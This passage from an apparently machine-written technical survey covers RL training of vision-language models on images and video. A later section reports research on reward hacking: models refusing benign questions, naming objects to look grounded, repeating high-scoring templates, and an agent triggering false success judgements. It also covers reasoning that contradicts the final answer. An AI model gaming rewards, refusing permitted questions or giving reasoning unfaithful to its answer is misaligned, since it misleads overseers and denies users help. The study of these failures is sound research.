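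Wang and colleagues' comparison of ways to damage an image fits this division of labour. They rejected noise as a way of hiding content because objects stayed recognisable even under heavy noise, but that same property makes noise suitable for the stability term. They also combined PAPO with NoisyRollout, a method that generates some of the training answers from slightly altered images. For the 3B model, GRPO averaged 47.9, PAPO 49.9, NoisyRollout 50.6, and PAPO with NoisyRollout 51.9. This is only indirect support, because NoisyRollout has no stability term.

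Neither of Gao and colleagues' two terms checks whether the policy reads the image correctly. A policy that always misreads a particular 1 as a 7 still satisfies both terms, because its output will change when the image is masked and stay steady under noise. Noise can also hide details that matter, such as a minus sign next to a coordinate, and the stability term then trains the policy to give the same answer whether or not it can see the sign. The case for the objective also rests partly on Gao and colleagues' finding that trained models hardly need the image, which other tests contradict.

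### Cost and evidence of better perception

All of these methods make training more expensive, though in different places.

| Method | Prepared before training | Added during training |
|---|---|---|
| Perception-R1 | Facts from Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions | A 32B text judge; 44.5% more time per step |
| PEARL | Checklists from GPT-4.1 | Five short checklist attempts per problem |
| AVAR | 30,600 worked solutions from three models | An SFT stage, then attention ratios for every answer |
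| PAPO | Nothing | A pass with the masked image; 19% more time per step at 3B, 42% at 7B |
| TPAE | Nothing | A pass with the masked image and statistics for each token |

Perception-R1's judge used eight GPUs, as many as the policy, and the judge's GPUs were idle 69% of the time. PEARL offsets the computation for its extra answers by skipping some problems, and Zhang and colleagues report that it took less time to train than DAPO. Gao and colleagues' objective needs predictions for two altered images instead of PAPO's one.

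Higher scores on maths tests don't establish that a model sees better, as blind training shows. Perception-R1 has the most direct evidence of better perception. Annotators repeated the count on the 50 geometry problems and found that the trained model correctly read ten that the untrained model had misread, but misread two that the untrained model had read correctly. Correct readings therefore rose from 22 to 30, compared with 24 for ordinary GRPO. A difference this large from the untrained model would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The sample is small, the problems resemble the training data, and the reward had taught the model to describe diagrams before solving them. But accuracy also rose on problems shown entirely as images, from 47.1% with GRPO to 50.1% on MathVerse and from 37.1% to 40.3% on MMMU-Pro.

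For PAPO, Wang and colleagues took 60 problems on which the GRPO model had made a perception error. The PAPO model solved 41% of them, made another perception error on 24% and a different kind of error on 25%. This selection favours PAPO, because answers vary between attempts and the GRPO model would also have solved some of these problems on a second try, though nobody measured how many. A test of reading text in images shows a smaller effect, with the 7B model scoring 31.2% after GRPO and 32.1% after PAPO. PAPO doesn't make the model more easily distracted by irrelevant images, as the two 7B models scored 50.8% and 50.6% on text-only questions accompanied by random noise.

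Zhang and colleagues sorted errors on We-Math by type and found that GRPO reduced reasoning errors but barely changed perception errors, while PEARL reduced both. They also report that the average score on seven general and perceptual tests rose from 62.1 to 68.0, but they compare PEARL only with the untrained model, so ordinary GRPO might account for much of the gain. AVAR's higher attention score is weak evidence because training directly rewarded a similar ratio. However, its score on HallusionBench, which the reward doesn't measure, rose from 50.7 to 59.5 over all three training stages. TPAE's annotators checked where errors occurred before training but did not check whether training reduced them.

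Ye and colleagues' paired images would be a stricter test for all five methods. A model that reads images better should get both right, while one that has only become more sensitive to the image may change its answer between the two and still get one wrong.

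## Preference and reward training on video

With video, a model can also neglect the order of the frames. If one frame shows a cup on a table and another shows it in pieces on the floor, a model can guess what happened without knowing which frame came first. Researchers have adapted DPO and GRPO to video, and several of the newer methods are meant to reward models directly for using frame order.

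### Sampled frames and easy questions

A VLM receives a video as a series of still frames, each converted into visual tokens. An hour of video at one frame per second has 3,600 frames, or 460,800 tokens at 128 tokens per frame. Most projects therefore sample a fixed number of frames at even intervals. Sampling 16 frames from an hour-long video leaves 3 minutes and 45 seconds between frames, so a shorter event can fall between two of them.

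Models can answer many video questions without the video. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, gave leading models only the questions and answer options from Video-MME, a general test of video understanding. GPT-5 answered 48.2% correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.2%. Random guessing scores 25%, so some of these correct answers were luck. If Gemini guessed at random whenever it couldn't answer from the text, it could answer about 44% of the questions from the text. One training question that Zhang and colleagues examined is about how a cookie changes after being decorated, and the answer is that it becomes more colourful.

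Frame order often matters little too. In *RiskCueBench* (2026), which tests whether models can anticipate dangers such as car crashes, shuffling or reversing the frames lowered performance by only 1% to 3%. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that LLaVA-OneVision still does well on existing benchmarks with shuffled frames, at both 7 and 72 billion parameters. These results could mean that the models can't follow order or that the questions don't require it. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) helps separate these explanations. Shuffling slightly raised Qwen3-VL's score on one emotion dataset, from 0.551 to 0.554, but caused large drops in specialised vision models, so the order did carry information that those models used.

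### Judging answers from captions

*Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024) trains LLaVA-Hound-DPO using a judge that has no access to the video. GPT-4V writes a detailed caption from ten frames, and the model in training answers a question about the video six times. ChatGPT scores each answer from 1 to 5 using the caption, the question and a reference answer. Each preference pair combines a chosen answer that scored at least 3 with a rejected answer that scored below 3. Scoring 120,000 answers cost less than $20 and produced 17,000 pairs.

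DPO on these pairs raised average accuracy on three sets of short video questions from 62.7% to 70.8%. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the reference answers as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected, accuracy on their other tests fell about three points below the SFT model's. This fits the earlier evidence that a model learns little through DPO from answers it wouldn't write itself.

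The judge, ChatGPT, can't check anything that happened between the ten frames or that GPT-4V left out of the caption. To test the judge, the team had GPT-4V score answers directly from the frames. GPT-4V gave the higher score to the same answer as ChatGPT in just over 70% of pairs, excluding ties, and the correlation between their scores was 0.47. Even this agreement may overstate the judge's reliability, because GPT-4V also wrote the captions, so an event it misinterprets could cause errors in both models' scores.

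ChatGPT also graded the tests. On the team's own benchmark, an answer counts as correct if it scores at least 3, the same cutoff that separated chosen from rejected answers in training. For one group of videos, accuracy rose from 66.6% to 76.6%, but the average score rose only from 3.05 to 3.18. DPO seems to have moved many answers just above the cutoff. Results also varied with the version of ChatGPT used for grading. On the short questions, the same DPO model averaged 82.0%, 70.8% and 77.6% under three versions, though it beat the SFT model by at least seven points each time.

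A judge that is given the frames might still miss their order. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tested reward models for generated video and found that they were worst at detecting shuffled and frozen frames.

### Pairs made by withholding frames

*Temporal Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TPO, which creates preference pairs by showing the video model different frames for the chosen and rejected answers. An image model captions the frames in one segment of a video, and GPT-4o-mini uses the captions to write questions. The video model sees the whole segment when it produces the chosen answer. For the rejected answer, it sees either frames from elsewhere in the video or only some of the segment's frames. GPT-4o-mini then checks the answers against the captions and discards pairs in which the chosen answer looks wrong or the rejected one looks better.

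Li and colleagues trained LongVA-7B on 10,000 pairs with the DPO loss plus an SFT term on the chosen answer. The table compares accuracy on three tests that use long or varied videos.

| Training of LongVA-7B | LongVideoBench | MLVU | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 58.8 | 52.6 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 52.7 | 58.9 | 53.9 |
| LLaVA-Hound's method on the same videos | 52.6 | 59.3 | 53.7 |
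| TPO without the caption filter | 52.5 | 60.1 | 53.6 |
| TPO | 54.2 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

More than half of the gain depends on the filter. Like LLaVA-Hound's judge, the filter uses descriptions of separate frames, so it can't verify answers about speed, direction or brief movements.

Despite its name, TPO trains a model to find the relevant moment in a video rather than to learn the order of events, because both kinds of rejected answer come from missing frames. The model did seem to get better at finding that moment. On MLVU, LongVA got worse when its input grew from 64 to 128 frames, while the TPO version kept improving. Part of the change may come from wording. A model that sees the wrong frames will often reply that the video doesn't show the answer, and DPO can train it to avoid such replies regardless of what the video shows. In one of the paper's examples, LongVA replies that a video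 gives no sales figure, while the trained model correctly answers 29%.

### Temporal GRPO in Video-R1

Feng, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Video-R1*, changed the GRPO reward to favour answers that depend on frame order. They started with SFT on 165,000 worked solutions by a larger model, then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on questions about videos and still images. Their method, T-GRPO, treats each video question as follows:

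1. The policy writes eight answers with up to 16 frames in the right order.
2. It writes four more with the same frames shuffled.
3. A program computes the share of correct answers in each set, $p$ for ordered frames and $\tilde p$ for shuffled ones.
4. If $p \ge \tilde p$, every correct answer in the ordered set earns a bonus of 0.3.

With $r_i$ as the usual reward for correctness and format, the rule is

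$$R_i = r_i + 0.3\cdot\mathbf{1}[o_i\ \text{correct}]\cdot\mathbf{1}[p \ge \tilde p].$$

A correct answer of 320 to 512 tokens earns another 0.2, to encourage reasoning of moderate length.

According to the paper's text, the ordered set must do better, but the formula's condition, $p \ge \tilde p$, also allows the bonus for a tie. A policy that is right half the time regardless of order would meet this condition by chance on 58% of questions.

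Suppose five of the eight ordered answers and two of the four shuffled ones are correct. Then $p = 0.625$ and $\tilde p = 0.5$, so the five correct ordered answers receive the bonus. The table shows the advantages when all answers are well formatted, first without the length reward and then with two correct answers receiving it.

| Answer | Without the order bonus | With the order bonus |
|---|---|---|
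| *No length reward* | | |
| Correct | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| Wrong | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| *Two answers earn the length reward* | | |
| Correct, 320 to 512 tokens | +0.99 | +0.95 |
| Correct, other lengths | +0.61 | +0.65 |
| Wrong | −1.28 | −1.28 |

When answers differ only in correctness, the bonus has no effect, because it only widens the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, and GRPO's normalisation cancels that. When the length reward also applies, the bonus slightly weakens the length reward's effect. The bonus can matter more when answers differ in format or earn partial credit, but the formula gives the policy little incentive to use frame order.

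The measured gains are therefore surprising. The table gives accuracy for the 7B Qwen2.5-VL, which wrote out its reasoning in every column.

| Test | Untrained, 16 frames | Plain GRPO, 16 frames | T-GRPO, 16 frames | Untrained, 64 frames | T-GRPO, 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (indoor space) | 27.7 | 32.7 | 34.6 | 31.4 | 37.1 |
| VideoMMMU (lectures) | 47.8 | 48.3 | 49.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |
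| MMVU (expert knowledge) | 59.2 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 60.0 | 63.8 |
| MVBench (mixed tasks) | 57.4 | 61.1 | 62.7 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| TempCompass (motion and order) | 72.2 | 71.3 | 72.6 | 72.9 | 73.2 |
| Video-MME (general) | 53.1 | 54.5 | 57.4 | 59.6 | 61.4 |

T-GRPO beat plain GRPO by an average of 1.9 points. But its lead was smallest on TempCompass, the test most concerned with time, and Feng and colleagues report only one score for each variant. Removing the still images from training lowered scores more, by 3.0 points on average. A 72B model judged that 75.0% of answers to time-related questions showed temporal reasoning with T-GRPO, compared with 60.2% without it. This measures how the answers read, and a model can write "first" and "then" without having used the order of the frames.

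### Making the order of frames count

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) avoid the cancellation with TGPO, the method they present in *Incentivizing Temporal-Awareness in Egocentric Video Understanding Models*. TGPO subtracts the reward of one answer to the shuffled video from the reward of every answer to the ordered video. Normalising within each group would cancel this subtraction too, so TGPO computes the mean and standard deviation over the whole batch.

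Suppose a batch has two questions, each with eight answers, six of them correct. With shuffled frames, the model gets question A wrong and question B right. The correct answers to A keep a reward of 1 and get an advantage of +1.13. For the correct answers to B, the reward falls to 0 and the advantage is −0.38, so training makes these correct answers less likely. This shifts training towards questions that depend on frame order, but it may worsen answers to the others. Xu and colleagues report that TGPO beat GRPO and GSPO on five tests of first-person video, using a 3B model and 32 frames.

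Other methods compare what the model writes for the original video and for a reordered version. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) rewards an answer for differing from the model's answer to the reversed video, and adds a second reward for staying close to the reference answer. *EvoVid* (2026) has a model write its own training questions and rewards those that are sensitive to frame order. Shuffling the frames to test this sensitivity raised the average over six benchmarks by 0.7 points, while reversing them raised it by 0.2.

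*ChronoVision* (2026) takes a more direct approach by making the frame order the answer. The model has to put six shuffled frames back in sequence, for example frames of coloured blocks moving from stack to stack. The GRPO stage added 3.2 points on familiar tasks and 2.8 on unfamiliar ones.

### Rewarding overlap in time

Datasets that mark when an event happens allow a reward like the box rewards described earlier. *VideoChat-R1* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) asks the model for the start and end of an event and rewards the answer by its IoU with the correct interval, measured over time instead of area.

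In one example, a man lets go of a steering wheel, and the correct interval runs from 6.1 to 18.3 seconds. The SFT model answered 9.8 to 32.6 seconds. The two intervals share 8.5 seconds and together cover 26.5, so the IoU is 0.32. An answer of 7 to 19 seconds would score 0.88.

Guessing earns a higher reward here than with boxes. If the clip lasts 33 seconds, naming the whole clip scores 0.37, more than the SFT model's answer. The same guess for a 12-second event in an hour-long video scores 0.003, so the reward gives a stronger incentive to use the video's content when the event fills little of the video.

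The table shows results after one pass through 5,338 examples from Charades-STA. ActivityNet tests the same skill on other videos, and the last column gives accuracy on the short videos in Video-MME.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Charades-STA, mean IoU | ActivityNet, mean IoU | Video-MME, short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 21.1 | 71.3 |
| SFT | 46.3 | 20.6 | could not answer properly |
| GRPO, direct answers | 58.7 | 31.9 | 72.6 |
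| GRPO, written reasoning | 59.3 | 30.7 | 73.6 |

GRPO's skill transferred to new videos and SFT's didn't. Written reasoning made little difference to locating events.

Rewarding only the answer can make a model more accurate without making it much better at finding the evidence. On NExT-GQA, the model has to answer a question and name the video interval that supports its answer. Training with only the answer reward raised accuracy from 59.5% to 70.2%, but the mean IoU of the intervals rose only from 15.4 to 16.2. When Li and colleagues also rewarded the interval, mean IoU reached 35.1 and accuracy was 68.7%.

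Later methods build on the time reward. *VideoChat-R1.5* (2025) has the model look at the video in repeated passes. *DELTAVID* (2026) multiplies the IoU in time by the IoU of a box, so an answer with the right moment (0.8) but the wrong place (0.1) earns only 0.08. *Think Visually Across Space and Time* (2026) tested separate rewards for time and place on questions about motion. The final boxes had an average IoU of 59.4 with both rewards, 55.4 without the time reward and 57.4 without the place reward. *Temporal-Aware Reasoning Optimization for Video Temporal Grounding* (2026) shuffles only the frames around the event's start and end and rewards reasoning that the shuffling makes less probable. The model earns this reward only if its predicted interval is accurate enough.

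### Varying the frames and filtering the questions

In ordinary GRPO, every answer in a group comes from the same frames. If those frames miss the decisive moment, all the answers are likely to fail and the model learns nothing from the group. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *FrameGRPO*, generate some answers from the full 32 frames and the others from a random smaller number. If all the full-frame answers fail, a correct answer from $f$ frames gets a bonus of $0.2\log(32/f)$. They add the bonus to the advantage after normalisation, so it doesn't cancel out, unlike the bonus in T-GRPO. The update then treats every answer as if the model had seen all 32 frames.

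| 7B model | Video-MME | TempCompass | VSI-Bench | Video-MMMU | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 57.4 | 72.9 | 31.9 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 59.6 | 73.8 | 36.3 | 51.3 | 57.6 |
| Video-R1 | 60.0 | 73.2 | 36.7 | 51.8 | 57.9 |
| Plain GRPO | 60.0 | 74.4 | 34.1 | 52.0 | 58.1 |
| FrameGRPO | 61.3 | 74.9 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 59.6 |

The plain GRPO model was trained on 8,000 video questions from Video-R1's dataset, chosen because the model answered them correctly only some of the time. It matched Video-R1 without any reward for frame order. FrameGRPO's further gain depends on the size of its bonus, since raising the bonus coefficient from 0.2 to 0.3 cut the average to 58.4. FrameGRPO also gives its largest bonus, 0.69, to a correct answer from a single frame, the answer most likely to be a lucky guess.

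Removing training questions that don't need the video also helps. *Watch Before You Answer* dropped the 31% of Video-R1's training questions that GPT-5-mini could answer from text alone. GRPO on the rest, combined with techniques from DAPO and Video-R1, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on three tests from 54.6% to 56.8% with 16 frames. On the test questions that need the video, the average rose from 42.9% to 45.2%. Training on the filtered questions beat training on the full set by up to 6.2 points.

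In the same comparison, Video-R1 averaged 52.0%, below the untrained model. This conflicts with its published gains partly because the baselines differ. When Feng and colleagues had the untrained model write out its reasoning, it scored 53.1% on Video-MME, compared with 58.2% in the newer test.

The main obstacle to training on long videos is having to process thousands of frames for every answer in a group. *Scaling RL to Long Videos* (2025) computes the visual features once, reuses them across answers and splits the input between GPUs. One machine with eight GPUs can then train on hour-long videos of 3,600 frames. The resulting model, LongVILA-R1-7B, accepts up to 8,192 frames and scores 65.1% on Video-MME without subtitles. With 16 frames, it scored 55.5% in the *Watch Before You Answer* comparison.

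### Testing trained models with shuffled frames

In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) tested directly whether GRPO makes models use frame order. They trained four models for 1,200 steps on CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated videos of colliding objects, with rewards for correct answers and format. They then tested each model on 105 four-option questions about what would have happened if something had been different. Each model was tested with eight frames in order, with the same frames shuffled, and with no frames.

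| Model | Training | In order | Shuffled | No frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Before | 37.1% | 40.0% | 17.1% |
| | After | 41.9% | 42.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Before | 16.2% | 20.0% | 4.8% |
| | After | 35.2% | 22.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Before | 66.7% | 67.6% | 16.2% |
| | After | 63.8% | 66.7% | 31.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Before | 7.6% | 10.5% | 18.1% |
| | After | 30.5% | 30.5% | 23.8% |

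Only the 4B model gained a clear advantage from ordered frames. Across all the models, training data and tests in the study, 38 of 41 confidence intervals for that advantage included zero. The intervals were typically about ten points wide, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed.

Without frames, most of the scores that improved rose from below chance to about 25%. Learning to pick a valid option every time would be enough to explain that, so these gains aren't clear evidence of blind training.

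Sadhu and Cooper also trained the three Qwen models on tasks about temporal order, such as unshuffling clips and detecting whether a video runs backwards. This training improved the 4B model's answers on CLEVRER without making them depend on frame order. The model scored 50.5% with ordered frames and 49.5% with shuffled ones.

Training the 8B model only on synthetic videos reduced its accuracy on questions from NExT-QA, which uses real videos, from 70.7% to 44.0%. Adding real-video questions to the training data kept accuracy at 69.7%.

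A separate experiment compared GRPO with SFT on the 8B model, with three runs of each on the same question pool. On new CLEVRER questions, the model scored 60.7% before training, 67.4% after GRPO and 71.3% after SFT, so GRPO's advantage over SFT in VideoChat-R1 doesn't hold for every video task. Putting frames in order rather than shuffling them helped 2.8 points less after GRPO than after SFT, but the interval, from 6.6 points less to 0.9 points more, includes zero.

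Shuffling is an imperfect test because shuffled frames can still reveal what happened. Sadhu and Cooper suggest training on questions whose correct answer changes when the same events happen in a different but plausible order. Pairs of such sequences would serve the same purpose for time as Ye and colleagues' twin images serve for position.

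## Reward hacking and reasoning that contradicts the answer

In reward hacking, a model earns more reward during training while getting worse at the task. Examples include VLM-R1's surplus boxes and the erratic text that raised PAPO's bonus. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to compression. A reward reduces many qualities of an answer to one number, so answers of very different quality can get the same score.

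### When to answer and when to refuse

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The models had to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. The questions came from publicly available safety benchmarks, and a language model labelled each one benign, risky or ambiguous. After SFT, the models trained with GRPO on 649 benign and risky questions. A second training set added ambiguous ones.

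The simplest reward, called outcome-only, depends on the label and on whether the output contains a phrase such as "I cannot".

| Question | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The rule ignores the image and the content of the answer, apart from small adjustments for length and repetition. Any text without a refusal phrase counts as a good answer to a benign question.

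Yao and colleagues attribute the models' excessive refusals to the uneven rewards. This is clearly right for ambiguous questions, where refusing always gets a higher reward. It is less clear for the other questions, because GRPO's normalisation largely cancels the difference between a reward gap of 6 points and one of 3. The length penalty of 0.01 per word may matter more than it seems. If all eight outputs for a benign question are answers, their rewards differ mainly because of length, and normalisation gives the shortest ones full-sized positive advantages.

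The study distinguishes three kinds of reward hacking. In decision hacking, the model makes a wrong choice that earns a high reward, such as refusing a harmless question. In evidence hacking, it mentions objects to appear grounded in the image without using it. In reward-form hacking, it repeats a high-scoring template whatever the question.

### Measuring the failures

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, serves as the oracle, whose judgements are treated as correct. It receives the image, the question, the label and a reference answer, and judges whether an output is a hack. The reward hacking rate is the share of all outputs that it marks as hacks. The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, counting only outputs that receive a higher reward than the SFT model's answer to the same question.

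Suppose 40 of 100 outputs are hacks, and the reward rose for 50 of the 100, including 25 of the hacks. The hack rate is then 40% overall and 50% where the reward rose. Where the reward didn't rise, the rate is 30% (15 of 50), so training has favoured the failures. The measure doesn't account for whether the SFT model's answer was already a hack, so it can't establish that training created a particular failure.

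Two further measures compare the SFT model with the trained one. The oracle scores each model's answer to a question from 0 to 10. The reward-oracle gap is the trained model's average score minus the SFT model's, and the worse rate is the share of questions on which the trained model scored lower.

### Larger models and better rewards

With the outcome-only reward, the hacking rate fell from 42.6% for the 2B model to 18.3% for the 32B model. But 54.9% of the 32B model's answers scored lower than before reinforcement learning, and scores fell by 0.64 points on average.

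A second reward, called answer-aware, adds a bonus for words that the output shares with a reference answer. The bonus is three times the square root of the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the output, so 36% earns 1.8 and 64% earns 2.4. A third reward adds keyword checks for visual evidence. The table gives results on the test set without ambiguous questions.

| Model | Hacking, outcome-only | Hacking, answer-aware | Hacking, with keyword evidence | Average change, answer-aware | Worse rate, answer-aware |
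|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

The answer-aware reward made the average change positive at every size, though barely at 8B, but more than a quarter of answers still got worse even in the best case. At 2B and 32B, the newly rewarded failure rate exceeded the hacking rate under both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward, so a rising reward was still weak evidence that the answer had improved.

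Ambiguous questions made hacking more common. For the 2B model, the hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward and from 25.5% to 30.6% with the answer-aware reward. A direct incentive to refuse these questions can't fully explain the increase, because the answer-aware reward removed that incentive by cutting the score for refusing from +2.0 to −0.2.

### Keyword checks and model judges

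For each image, the keyword reward uses a list of about 19 objects, attributes and actions that a model extracted beforehand. The reward rises when an output mentions items on the list and falls when it uses words found in neither the list nor the reference answer. An output can earn the bonus just by naming the listed objects, even if its answer doesn't use them.

This reward produced more hacking than the answer-aware one at all four sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. Each difference is 7 to 11 of the 320 test questions, so any one could be due to chance, but all four are in the same direction.

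Yao and colleagues tried a different check on chart questions. They supplemented the answer-aware reward with a judge that rates an answer as grounded, partly grounded or not grounded in the image. The hacking rate was 10.0% with the answer-aware reward alone and 8.5% with the judge added. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the check is reliable. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reliability, because the keyword checks were tested on safety questions instead of charts. The judge was also the same model as the oracle, Qwen3-VL-235B, so the policy may partly have learned what that model accepts.

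Relying on one oracle limits the whole study. No large human evaluation confirms its judgments, and it belongs to the same family as the models it grades.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a VLM provided the reward by judging whether an agent had assembled a nut. The VLM often reported success too early, and the agent learned to trigger these false reports. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the agent never completed the task. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) cites evidence that harmless changes in how the input is presented can also make VLM judges unreliable.

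The order in which a judge receives information can also matter. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) trains a model to write web-page code, using a VLM judge to score screenshots and identify faulty lines of code. When the judge received the screenshot and code together and its line-level feedback had full weight, the share of programs that compiled ended 23.6 points below its peak. Cutting the weight to a fifth reduced the drop to 10.8 points. Having the judge score the screenshot before it received the code reduced the drop to 2.0 points, probably because the code could no longer influence the visual score.

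### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO under a bad reward

Yao and colleagues compared algorithms using a deliberately extreme reward, which is maximized by refusing every question in the same words. One exact refusal sentence gets +5, other text containing "sorry" or "cannot" gets +1, and everything else gets −1, with a deduction for long outputs.

| Algorithm | Hacking rate at 2B | Hacking rate at 8B |
|---|---|---|
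| GRPO | 48% to 53% across sizes | 48% to 53% across sizes |
| RLOO | 67% to 68% across sizes | 67% to 68% across sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 45.5% |

GRPO's normalisation may explain its lead over RLOO. If one of eight outputs contains the exact sentence and the others receive −1, RLOO gives the successful output an advantage of 6. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, reducing the advantage to 2.65, so the model learns the template more slowly with GRPO. Yao and colleagues credit DAPO's improvement at larger sizes to its separate upper and lower clipping limits, but their listed settings have a single limit of 0.2.

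They recommend GRPO when the reward may be unreliable. The evidence is narrow, because the test mostly measures how fast each algorithm learns a bad rule in two passes over 500 examples. GRPO was also the slowest to reach high reward, and longer training might have narrowed its lead. It may also be slow to learn a good reward.

### How often the reasoning and the answer disagree

An ordinary reward for correct answers allows a less visible failure, in which the model reasons towards one answer and gives another. In one example from the *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, a model describing a room says repeatedly that the room has one curtain, then chooses the option for two. Two is correct, so a rule that checks only the answer would give full reward.

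Three studies measured how often the reasoning contradicts the answer in models trained from the 7B Qwen2.5-VL. *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used questions about what a person should do next in videos of everyday activities. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) used spatial questions, such as which object is closer. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) used 2,500 questions from five maths and general benchmarks. In each study, a language model checked whether the reasoning matched the final answer, and the table gives the share of outputs in which it didn't.

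| Study | Before GRPO | After GRPO | With the study's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | | 42.1% | 17.6% |
| Kancheti and colleagues | 7.4% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Jia and colleagues | 5.0% | 19.2% | 3.0% |

The levels aren't comparable between studies. Chen and colleagues asked whether the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer, a stricter test than whether the two matched. The direction is clear, however. In Kancheti and colleagues' run, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1% over 1,000 steps while the mismatch rate more than tripled. (Their abstract gives the final rate as 24.5%, but the results section gives 26.1%.)

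Guessing probably explains part of the rise. Jia and colleagues describe cases in which a model calculates a value that isn't among the options and then picks the nearest one. If the guess is right, GRPO reinforces the mismatch between reasoning and answer along with it. But guessing among options can't be the only cause, because 14.7% of outputs for open questions were also inconsistent after training, compared with 20.4% for multiple-choice questions.

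The training data also matters. When Jia and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K, a set of text-only school maths problems, the mismatch rate on the image tests fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. A comparison run trained on image questions from ViRL39K ended at 8.2%. GSM8K answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so the model usually has to calculate them to get them right. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that images cause the problem.

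### Rewarding reasoning that leads to the answer

GRPO-CARE gives a bonus to correct answers that follow from the reasoning. For each correct answer, a reference model that slowly tracks the policy is given the question, the video and the policy's reasoning. The answer's score is the average probability the reference model assigns to its tokens, with probabilities above 0.95 counted as 0.95. Answers that score at least the group's average minus 0.01 earn an extra 0.5.

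Suppose four correct answers have probabilities of 0.99, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30. After capping, their average is 0.69, so the threshold is 0.68. The first two answers get a reward of 1.5 and the others get 1, not counting any format reward.

This raised consistency from 57.9% to 82.4%, and accuracy on the hardest level, which has unfamiliar places and tasks, from 46.7% to 53.4%. But GRPO-CARE also drops the KL penalty, and that change alone raised consistency to 70.0% and accuracy on the hardest level to 51.3%. Dropping the penalty without adding the bonus therefore produced about half of the gain in consistency and two thirds of the gain in accuracy.

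Chen and colleagues argue that the KL penalty restricts reasoning more than answers because reasoning has more tokens. The penalty can't be the only cause of inconsistency, because Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained without one and still saw reasoning become less consistent with answers, as reported in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*.

One weakness of the bonus is that the reference model has access to the video, so it can give the right answer a high probability even if the reasoning contributes nothing. Chen and colleagues also tried having the reference model write a new answer from the reasoning and rewarding the policy if that answer was correct. This gave the highest consistency, 86.4%, but accuracy on the hardest level was only 49.4%.

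### Constraints on consistency and grounding

Faithful GRPO checks the reasoning against both the answer and the image. A language model judges whether the answer follows from the reasoning. A VLM marks each sentence that makes a claim about the image as correct or incorrect, and the grounding score is the share marked correct. If the reasoning includes bounding boxes and the dataset provides ground-truth boxes, a third score measures their overlap.

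Instead of adding these scores to the reward, Kancheti and colleagues set a minimum for each. The consistency and grounding scores should average at least 0.95 over the correct answers in a batch. Restricting them to correct answers prevents the policy from scoring well with coherent reasoning towards a wrong answer. Each score $k$ has a weight $\lambda_k$, which changes after every batch:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\lambda_k + 0.05\,(\tau_k - \bar c_k),\; 0,\; 5\big), \qquad \hat A = \hat A_{\mathrm{task}} + \sum_k \lambda_k \hat A_k.$$

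Here $\tau_k$ is the minimum and $\bar c_k$ is the batch average. If consistency averages 0.75, its weight rises by 0.01 per batch until the average improves. The weight falls when the average is above the minimum.

The program computes advantages separately for each score, then adds them. Suppose all five answers to a question are correct, but one contradicts its reasoning. The task advantages are all zero, so ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from the group. The consistency advantages are +0.5 for each of the four consistent answers and −2.0 for the other, so training discourages the contradiction.

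| Training of the 7B model | Accuracy | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Consistency and box scores added to the reward | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Reward multiplied by these scores | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Separate advantages, consistency only | 66.2% | 0.5% |
| Separate advantages, all scores, fixed weights | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Faithful GRPO | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Most of the improvement in consistency does not depend on adjustable weights. Adding the scores to the ordinary reward removes most contradictions but lowers accuracy by 0.2 points. Adjustable weights raise accuracy by about a point compared with fixed ones.

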